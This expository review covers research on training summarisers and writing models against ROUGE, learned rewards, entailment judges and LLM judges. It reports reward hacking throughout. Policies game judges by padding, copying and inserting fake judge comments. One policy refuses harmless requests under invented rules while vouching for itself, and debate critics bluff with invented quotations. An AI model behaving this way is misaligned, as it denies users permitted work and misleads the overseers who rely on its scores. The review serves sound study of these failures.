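Training a neural summariser usually starts with raising the probability of each next word in a human-written summary. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) added reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each news article, the model wrote one summary by choosing the most likely word at every step and another by choosing words at random according to their probabilities. Training made the random version more probable if its ROUGE-L score was the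 higher of the two, and less probable if it was the lower.

The researchers compared models trained by imitation alone, with the ROUGE reward alone (starting from the imitation-trained model), and with a mixture of the two. Five crowd workers then rated each model's summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them. ROUGE scores here range from 0 to 100.

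| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores produced by far the least readable summaries. They tended to end in short, cut-off sentences. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, finished with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. The reference contains the words "race", "in" and "and", so these fragments could earn credit. The summary also has Button finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg in a race that Button never started. The reference uses nearly the same words about Lewis Hamilton, and ROUGE credits matching words regardless of which driver they describe.

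Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Combining imitation with the ROUGE reward solved the readability problem, probably because imitation penalises word sequences that people rarely write. The mixed model kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and got the highest ratings from readers, but its lead over imitation alone was about 0.3 points on each scale, and the paper gives no margin of error. The evidence that ROUGE did harm as the only reward is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helped as part of a mixture.

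Another way to protect the grammar is to avoid training the wording on the reward. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used one model to select sentences from the article and another to rewrite them, and applied reinforcement learning on ROUGE only to the selector. People who compared its summaries of 100 articles with those of an earlier system found them better on relevance and readability. The two systems differed in more than the reward, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ROUGE, but it shows that a summariser can be trained on ROUGE without producing sentence fragments.

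### Rewards learned from people's ratings

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) suspected that ROUGE was a poor target because it could not pick out the best summary of a given article. They tested this on 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 articles. Five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1, and a summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good met this standard.

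They then fitted a small network to the ratings. It took the article and the summary as input, without a reference summary, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were good. When they retrained the 2018 sentence selector with this reward in place of ROUGE, ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20. These ratings came from three people, who scored summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The new version got the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the old one on 15%. Six of the old version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the new version's.

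A second test compared three systems that copied whole sentences from the article. Five raters scored the summaries on 30 articles. Böhm and colleagues' system, trained on the learned reward, averaged 2.52, while two systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66. The lowest-rated system had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. Its summaries were about ten tokens longer than the others', which tends to raise ROUGE at these lengths. This comparison is less controlled than the first because the systems had different designs, and Böhm and colleagues' system also received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

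Böhm and colleagues stopped the retrained selector once a summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference, which was about as long as the original system's summaries. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the learned reward would have led to padding without this limit.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale to Reddit posts. Their labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times the size. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries full marks for overall quality, compared with 20% for an imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own. Part of the improvement came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. After an adjustment for length, labellers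 still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

The reward model also remained usable on summaries from the policies trained on its scores. It agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries from the larger imitation-trained model and 62% of pairs from the larger policy trained on those scores. But agreement among the labellers also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the pairs had become harder to tell apart.

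Stronger optimisation eventually made the summaries worse. Using an earlier version of the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with different penalties for moving away from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, people's preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Gao and colleagues' later formulas describe the same rise and fall, but Stiennon and colleagues measured it with human judgements.

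The most heavily optimised policy wrote summaries in garbled English and reused the same phrases across unrelated posts. One poster had summarised his own post by giving his age and saying that he would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then added several complaints and ended with a crude plea for change. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and an employee watching Netflix all contained the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer" and ended with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, which may be why the reward model kept scoring them highly.

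The pleas for help may have come from a bias the researchers found in their later reward models. They took summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. Many posts elsewhere on Reddit ask for advice, so a closing question would often have been a sign of a good summary.

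Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE directly with their learned rewards. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 drafts per post and had labellers assess each judge's choices. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under the learned rewards, then declined faster. Every judge chose from the same model's drafts, so this comparison avoids the design differences that complicate the earlier ones.

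### Rewards for factual consistency

Readers can like a summary that is wrong. Among the summaries that Böhm and colleagues examined was one that said the boxer Floyd Mayweather had promised to be on time, when the article said his opponent had. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, made this kind of error the target of training. Their judge was a classifier with 11 billion parameters that estimates the probability that a summary follows from its article. The full reward was

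(1 − α) × log p(summary follows from article) − α × log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where α sets the balance between factual consistency and staying close to the imitation-trained model π₀.

The main dataset was XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier research had found that only about 20% of the reference summaries followed from their sources. A model trained to imitate these summaries learns to add unsupported facts.

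For each of 100 articles, three raters answered yes-or-no questions about every summary. The figures below are the percentages of yes answers for the largest models, which also have 11 billion parameters.

| Summaries | Supported by the article | Salient | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 24% | 63% | 30% |
| Imitation | 27% | 62% | 35% |
| Consistency reward, α = 0.2 | 39% | 71% | 45% |
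| Consistency reward, α = 0.1 | 57% | 78% | 61% |

The reward covered only factual support, but readers also found the summaries more salient and concise, and just as easy to understand. The version with the weaker penalty did best on all three measures in the table, but it also sampled more varied summaries during training, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Neither version had reached the point where more optimisation makes summaries worse for readers.

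The judge was far too lenient, accepting 95% of the best policy's summaries when people found 57% supported. For the imitation model's summaries, the figures were 64% and 27%. Both measures therefore rose by about 30 percentage points, so the judge overestimated how accurate the summaries were but not how much they had improved. By majority vote, raters found 39 of the best policy's 100 summaries unsupported, and 28 of these had a small invented addition, such as a job title missing from the article. The judge had accepted most of these, so further training on the same reward could not have removed them.

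The improvement came with some loss of detail. The average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the α = 0.2 policy in which the judge's verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had left out a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of an arrest. In 13 it had used a vaguer expression, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Readers benefit when the policy omits false details, but the reward never penalises it for omitting true ones as well.

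With a smaller model, this became outright reward hacking. A policy with 220 million parameters, trained with the same settings, cut its summaries to about half the length of the references, while the larger policies changed theirs only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that the larger models were better at satisfying the reward and the penalty together, and that a larger π₀ may also assign lower probability to uninformative text, which would make the penalty more effective. Pang and colleagues' two-token summaries, which also came from training on a faithfulness reward, are a more extreme case of the same shortening.

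A policy can also avoid errors by copying. In the XSum experiment, copying increased only mildly. The share of summary words that appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied passages remained very short. Copying can increase much more in longer texts. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied models that write long answers from retrieved documents and found that they exploited faithfulness rewards by copying. Common defences only shifted the hacking elsewhere instead of stopping it. The paper also cites a study of AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to readers.

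### Why faithfulness judges reward copying

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, traced part of this problem to the judges. On SummEval, they tested FactCC and DAE, two models trained to detect unfaithful summaries. Both models' scores correlated more strongly with density, a measure of how long the passages copied from the article are, than with people's ratings of faithfulness. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.38 for DAE, and 0.59 and 0.36 for FactCC.

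This is easy to miss in SummEval as a whole, where copying and accuracy are correlated. Durmus and colleagues therefore looked separately at systems that were highly faithful (above 4.5 out of 5) and copied relatively little. The table shows how often each measure ranked a pair of systems in the same order as people did.

| Measure | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
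| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Judge trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Among the systems that paraphrased well, FactCC and DAE did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers trained the judge in the bottom row to detect errors while removing information about density from its internal representation. It did better in both columns, although 59% is still not much above chance. SummEval has only 16 systems with suitable ratings, so the figures for the smaller group are based on few pairs.

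Durmus and colleagues didn't train a summariser on these judges, and Roit and colleagues used a different classifier, so the two studies are separate pieces of evidence. Still, a policy trained on a judge like DAE could raise its score by copying longer passages, even if this didn't make its summaries more accurate. SummaC, the sentence-matching judge that had done well on scientific papers, also showed a bias towards copying. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, found that SummaC sometimes scored human-written summaries of several articles below machine summaries that mostly repeated the first paragraph of the source text.

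### Rewards for prediction and topic coverage

More recent experiments have rewarded summaries for being useful to another model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model at LinkedIn to condense a member's profile, job applications and searches into a short description. A larger model then read the description and a job advert and predicted whether the member would apply. One version of the reward gave one point for a correct prediction. Another depended on the predictor's confidence. When the member did apply, it was

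log p(yes) − log p(no),

with the sign reversed when the member did not. If the member applied and the predictor gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the reward was 0.4. At 0.9 and 0.1 it was 2.2, although the prediction was the same. Training therefore favoured anything that made a correct prediction more confident.

The log-probability reward made the summaries concentrate on the member's recent activity, which predicts applications well, and take little from other sources. In an example about a system administrator, the summary left out specific skills, such as Linux and Azure, that the untrained model had included. In their place was the claim that the "relevance score for these job types is extremely high", which contains no information about the member's career but could well push the predictor towards a confident yes.

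An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, detected only some of the damage. It rated the log-probability summaries 75% for conciseness and 85% for accuracy, compared with 94% and 90% for those from the version with the simpler reward. Its coverage scores were almost identical, at 80% and 81%. Coverage measured the share of input sources that a summary reflected, so a passing mention could count as much as a full account.

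The simpler reward also needed limits, because without them summaries grew rapidly and some included a list of jobs the member might like. Arora and colleagues added penalties for text over 150 tokens and for more than one paragraph. In a two-week trial with real users of LinkedIn's job search, the summaries produced with these penalties raised applications by 1.2% compared with a system that relied on hand-built features. Twenty LinkedIn employees who read summaries of themselves rated them about 4 out of 5 for both content and accuracy.

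Li and colleagues looked for a more obvious hack. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarise several documents at once, and rewarded it when the main topics of the summary matched those of the sources. The model could have exploited this reward by stuffing its summaries with topic words, but two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no case of this. If 1.5% of the summaries had been stuffed, there would have been only about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 200, so the problem was probably rare or absent.

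A penalty for missing the target length may have helped, since summaries in early trials were up to five times that length. The manual check provides little evidence about subtler faults. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1, rather than human readers, to compare overall quality. It preferred the trained model's news summaries to the original model's in 69% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the order in which it read them.

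Stuffing and padding still depend on the source text, but *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) found that one fixed text can score highly on neural metrics.

### When training on a metric helped readers

Summary length changed in most of these experiments, in the direction the reward favoured. ROUGE-2, the learned preferences and the LinkedIn predictor all rewarded extra content, so summaries grew longer. The entailment reward didn't rise with extra facts and fell with each one the article didn't support, so summaries shrank. Grammar and specific detail also got worse when a policy could lose them without lowering its score. Most of the successful runs protected these qualities separately, with measures such as continued imitation, a limit on length or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

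Readers benefited most clearly when the reward could correct faults in the examples that the model would otherwise have imitated. Roit and colleagues' best policy wrote summaries supported by the article more than twice as often as the people whose sentences served as XSum references. Stiennon and colleagues' policies beat the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. A ROUGE reward cannot correct faults in the reference in this way, because it gives full marks to an exact copy. This limit matters particularly for CNN/DailyMail. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 of its references that labellers had rated below the first three sentences of the article, and found that 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

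## Training writing models against LLM judges and rubrics

A ROUGE reward needs a reference summary, and an entailment reward needs a source article. Medical answers and creative writing often have neither, so developers train models on these tasks with an LLM judge's scores as the reward, often using a rubric. In several experiments from 2026, policies' scores from the training judge kept rising while their quality on a separate measure stalled or fell. Better judges reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The most promising remedy, a trained critic, has so far been tested mainly in mathematics.

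### Turning a rubric into a reward

The most detailed of these experiments is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at the company Scale AI. Every training question came with its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms of a disease. The judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was

total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria.

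The main policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model.

As an independent check, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of more capable models from three companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They did not use the panel's scores as rewards in training. The panel applied the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between the two sets of scores came from how the models applied the criteria. Using three model families also made the check less dependent on any one family's tendencies.

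On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

### Credit for criteria that a response does not meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked which criteria the training judge had newly credited, to find out how much of the policy's progress was real. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

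| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy improved at first. On medical questions, the panel's score for its responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation.

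Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The exploitation rate covers only newly credited criteria, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of all the judge's credits were wrong. A criterion counts as new each time the judge credits it again after dropping it, so even an unchanged policy would collect some wrong new credits. When a policy stops improving, mistakes also make up a larger share of its new credits. The falling scores from the panel and on HealthBench are therefore better evidence of harm than the rate alone.

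Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of them, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it treated something the response only implied as stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a response on the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions from each cause were nearly the same. The sorting relied on one-sentence explanations written by GPT-5.4, which may have made the two judges' mistakes look more alike than they were.

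The panel is also imperfect. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Although the two comparisons use different measures and responses, they suggest that the three models share some mistakes. Because GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been right.

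Running three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses to each question, and measured how probable the same policy found those responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

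The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. Its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. The gap's best point came within 100 steps of the panel's, whereas GPT-4o-mini's score gave no reason to stop before the end of training. Training also achieved little compared with showing the model the rubric. On medical questions, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score that a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts reached without the rubric.

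### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

A policy can also earn a high score from a judge that applies every criterion correctly, if the rubric omits something readers care about. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the untrained model with the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores. When the three panel models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of 500 questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

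| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged longer responses because 90% of their weight went to criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact or a piece of safety advice. Only 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. As responses met more of the inclusion criteria, they made more claims and so more false ones, although the proportion of claims that were false did not rise.

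A stronger judge cannot correct this, as one can see by splitting the error in the reward into two parts:

judge's score − quality = (judge's score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality).

Improving the judge brings its score closer to the correct rubric score, but doesn't bring the correct rubric score closer to quality, because that gap depends only on the rubric. For example, if an extra paragraph meets one more criterion but also contains a false statement that no criterion covers, even a perfect judge would raise the reward.

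The stronger judge helped overall, presumably because false credit had caused some of the damage. In GPT-5.4's ratings without the rubric, switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B cut the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the science policy beat the untrained model on only 37.6% of questions. The log-probability gap would not reveal this failure, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric. In these runs, the gap kept improving until the end of training.

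The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The judges working without a rubric were prompted to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they penalize the kind of response that the training produced, and no human readers compared the two models. The explanation based on the rubrics' weights also rests on correlations. Retraining the policy on rubrics that give more weight to errors and padding would test it directly.

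On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects there as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding bad content. But HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in the overall rating, because the judges gave that rating without a rubric and the policy had trained on the original rubrics. The difference must come from something else about the questions.

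### Changing which criteria count

A policy may learn to exploit a rubric because the same criteria earn points at every training step, so varying the criteria might make the rubric harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout* by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They used the same reduced rubric for all the responses to a question that GRPO compared with one another, so the scores remained comparable.

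They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' responses to separate questions from HealthBench's hard set or ResearchQA, a collection of questions about research. Sonnet costs about twenty times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini. The table gives Sonnet's peak scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, out of 100, and their average scores over steps 400 to 600.

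| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. By step 600, the science policy trained on full rubrics had fallen 21.5 points from its peak, and the one trained with half the criteria missing had fallen 16.4. In medicine, dropping half the criteria did not help the smallest policy, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

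One limitation of dropping criteria individually is that rubrics contain redundant criteria. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which removes the requirement half the time and improved the late scores further.

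Dropout is unlikely to help with qualities that the rubric omits. A random selection of the rubric's criteria contains no new ones, and over many steps the reduced rubrics favour the same responses on average as the full rubric does. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and describes this as complementary to methods such as dropout.

### Planting a bias to date the hacking

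In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang and colleagues got round this with CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known bias to an LLM judge. The reward is

ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, a warm tone, praise of the response within the response itself, and a fixed layout. The policy was Qwen3-4B, both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the tasks were following written instructions or answering HealthBench questions. The ordinary judge's score served as the measure of quality. When two of the researchers graded a sample of responses themselves, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

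Policies exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the bonus added at least a set amount to the average reward and the feature appeared in at least a set share of the top-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that occurred most often.

| Planted feature | Task | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
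|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Features with low ratios took much longer to spread, probably because training on the ordinary score was also discouraging them. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure leaves this factor out. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it also makes sense for summaries, where a habit that often accompanies good writing, such as a confident tone, should spread sooner than one that usually accompanies bad writing.

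Once hacking started, the share of responses with the feature generally rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B also produced it least reliably on request, succeeding 66% of the time compared with at least 95% for the other features.

These dates mark when a feature became common, not when quality began to fall. The bonus raises the average reward by half the share of responses that earn it, so the thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16% to 24% of responses. Separate tests measured the harm. On HealthBench, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, compared with 44.4 for the one rewarded for certain words, 43.2 for tone and 36.1 for self-praise. The untrained model scored 42.8, so only the policy rewarded for self-praise ended up worse than before training. On a test of following instructions, all three hacked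 policies scored below the untrained model.

Some of this damage did not show up in scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares chatbot answers. Among the policies trained to follow instructions, the one that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias.

Because Wang and colleagues knew the dates, they could test automatic detectors. Their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the change appears, and narrows down the step at which it began. They compared RHDA with Claude Code, which is a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor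 that checked 16 evenly spaced steps, one at a time. The table shows the total difference between each detector's dates and the reference dates.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 |
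| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor | 217, over three runs | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw scores | 300, over three runs | 3 of 6 |

With Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA was off by an average of 20 steps per run. The slow-spreading layout accounted for 82 of its 120 total steps of error. Claude Code made larger errors with the same model, so the search method itself seems to help. RHDA cost only about five cents per run.

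The test was easier than real monitoring in some ways. The detectors worked on finished logs, which included the policy's eventual behavior, so the results don't show that they would have caught the hacking in time. All six runs contained hacking, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Each run also had one planted bias that left visible traces in the text. Even so, RHDA sometimes dated the hacking well but gave a questionable explanation of it. In the medical run that rewarded certain words, its date was five steps early, but it identified the hack as increasing length.

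### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge is harder to hack if it reasons before giving a score. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard of quality. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its 0-to-9 scores for responses to a wide range of user requests. Some judges gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

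Every policy trained on a direct judge showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking, in which the training judge's score approached 9 while GPT-OSS-120B's score rose and then fell. With larger direct judges, up to 14 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B's score peaked higher and fell later. Policies trained on reasoning judges seemed to avoid this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B's scores for their responses rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly to a high level.

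Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from one of these policies, which had started from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to deceive both judges. In every response, it refused a harmless request (for example, to write an essay about personal habits), justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added text that vouched for its own answer. Liu and colleagues had already warned against such tricks in the judge's prompt, and adding more warnings did not help.

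The trick also worked on a different model, GPT-4.1, in a different kind of test. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A policy trained on a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again by writing deceptive text. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, so the tricks that policies learn don't always transfer this widely.

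The judges' accuracy was a poor predictor of these results. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning agreed with its scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. A judge of the same size that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone reached 0.85, yet policies trained on it showed the usual rise and fall in scores. Copying GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may have also copied its weaknesses, so that whatever fooled the small judge fooled the large one too. If so, the rising scores reflected a shared blind spot rather than better training. They also show a limit of checking whether two judges' scores diverge, as Yang and colleagues did, because here the scores rose together.

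Liu and colleagues also tried better rubrics. They had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for each request and gave it to a direct judge with 14 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 0.42 to 0.61. After fine-tuning, they raised it only from 0.88 to 0.90, and policies trained on this judge still hacked it.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

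A judge might also resist hacking if another model pointed out the flaws in each response. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) means training on an LLM judge's scores. They used mathematics problems so that they could check the answers, but they also intend the method for tasks such as summarising long documents.

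A single policy, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to act as a solver, which wrote a solution, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and gave eight separate verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, regardless of the correct answer, and the critic received the rest. For example, six favourable verdicts out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

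Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or critic's own. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

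Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer training a summariser cannot see true quality and so doesn't know when to stop. However, part of this stability may have come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no limit on length, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the replies often relied on emphasis and accusations.

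Two simpler remedies did worse than ordinary training. Having the judge compare two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, even though such comparison had helped GPT-5 judge pairs of chatbot replies. Requiring numbered steps lowered the peak, and a rapid decline followed.

A critic could probably help most with faithfulness in summaries, since it could quote a false sentence and the judge could check it against the source. The judge would find it harder to decide whether a summary is too long or omits too much. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may have more trouble recognising persuasive but unsound arguments in subjective tasks.

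### Optimising the prompt instead of the model

A developer can exploit a judge by accident, even without training a model. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems in which one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote another's prompt to raise the second model's score. In one system for checking contracts, a judge compared the model's explanation of a problem with a human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of legal terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding problems did not change.

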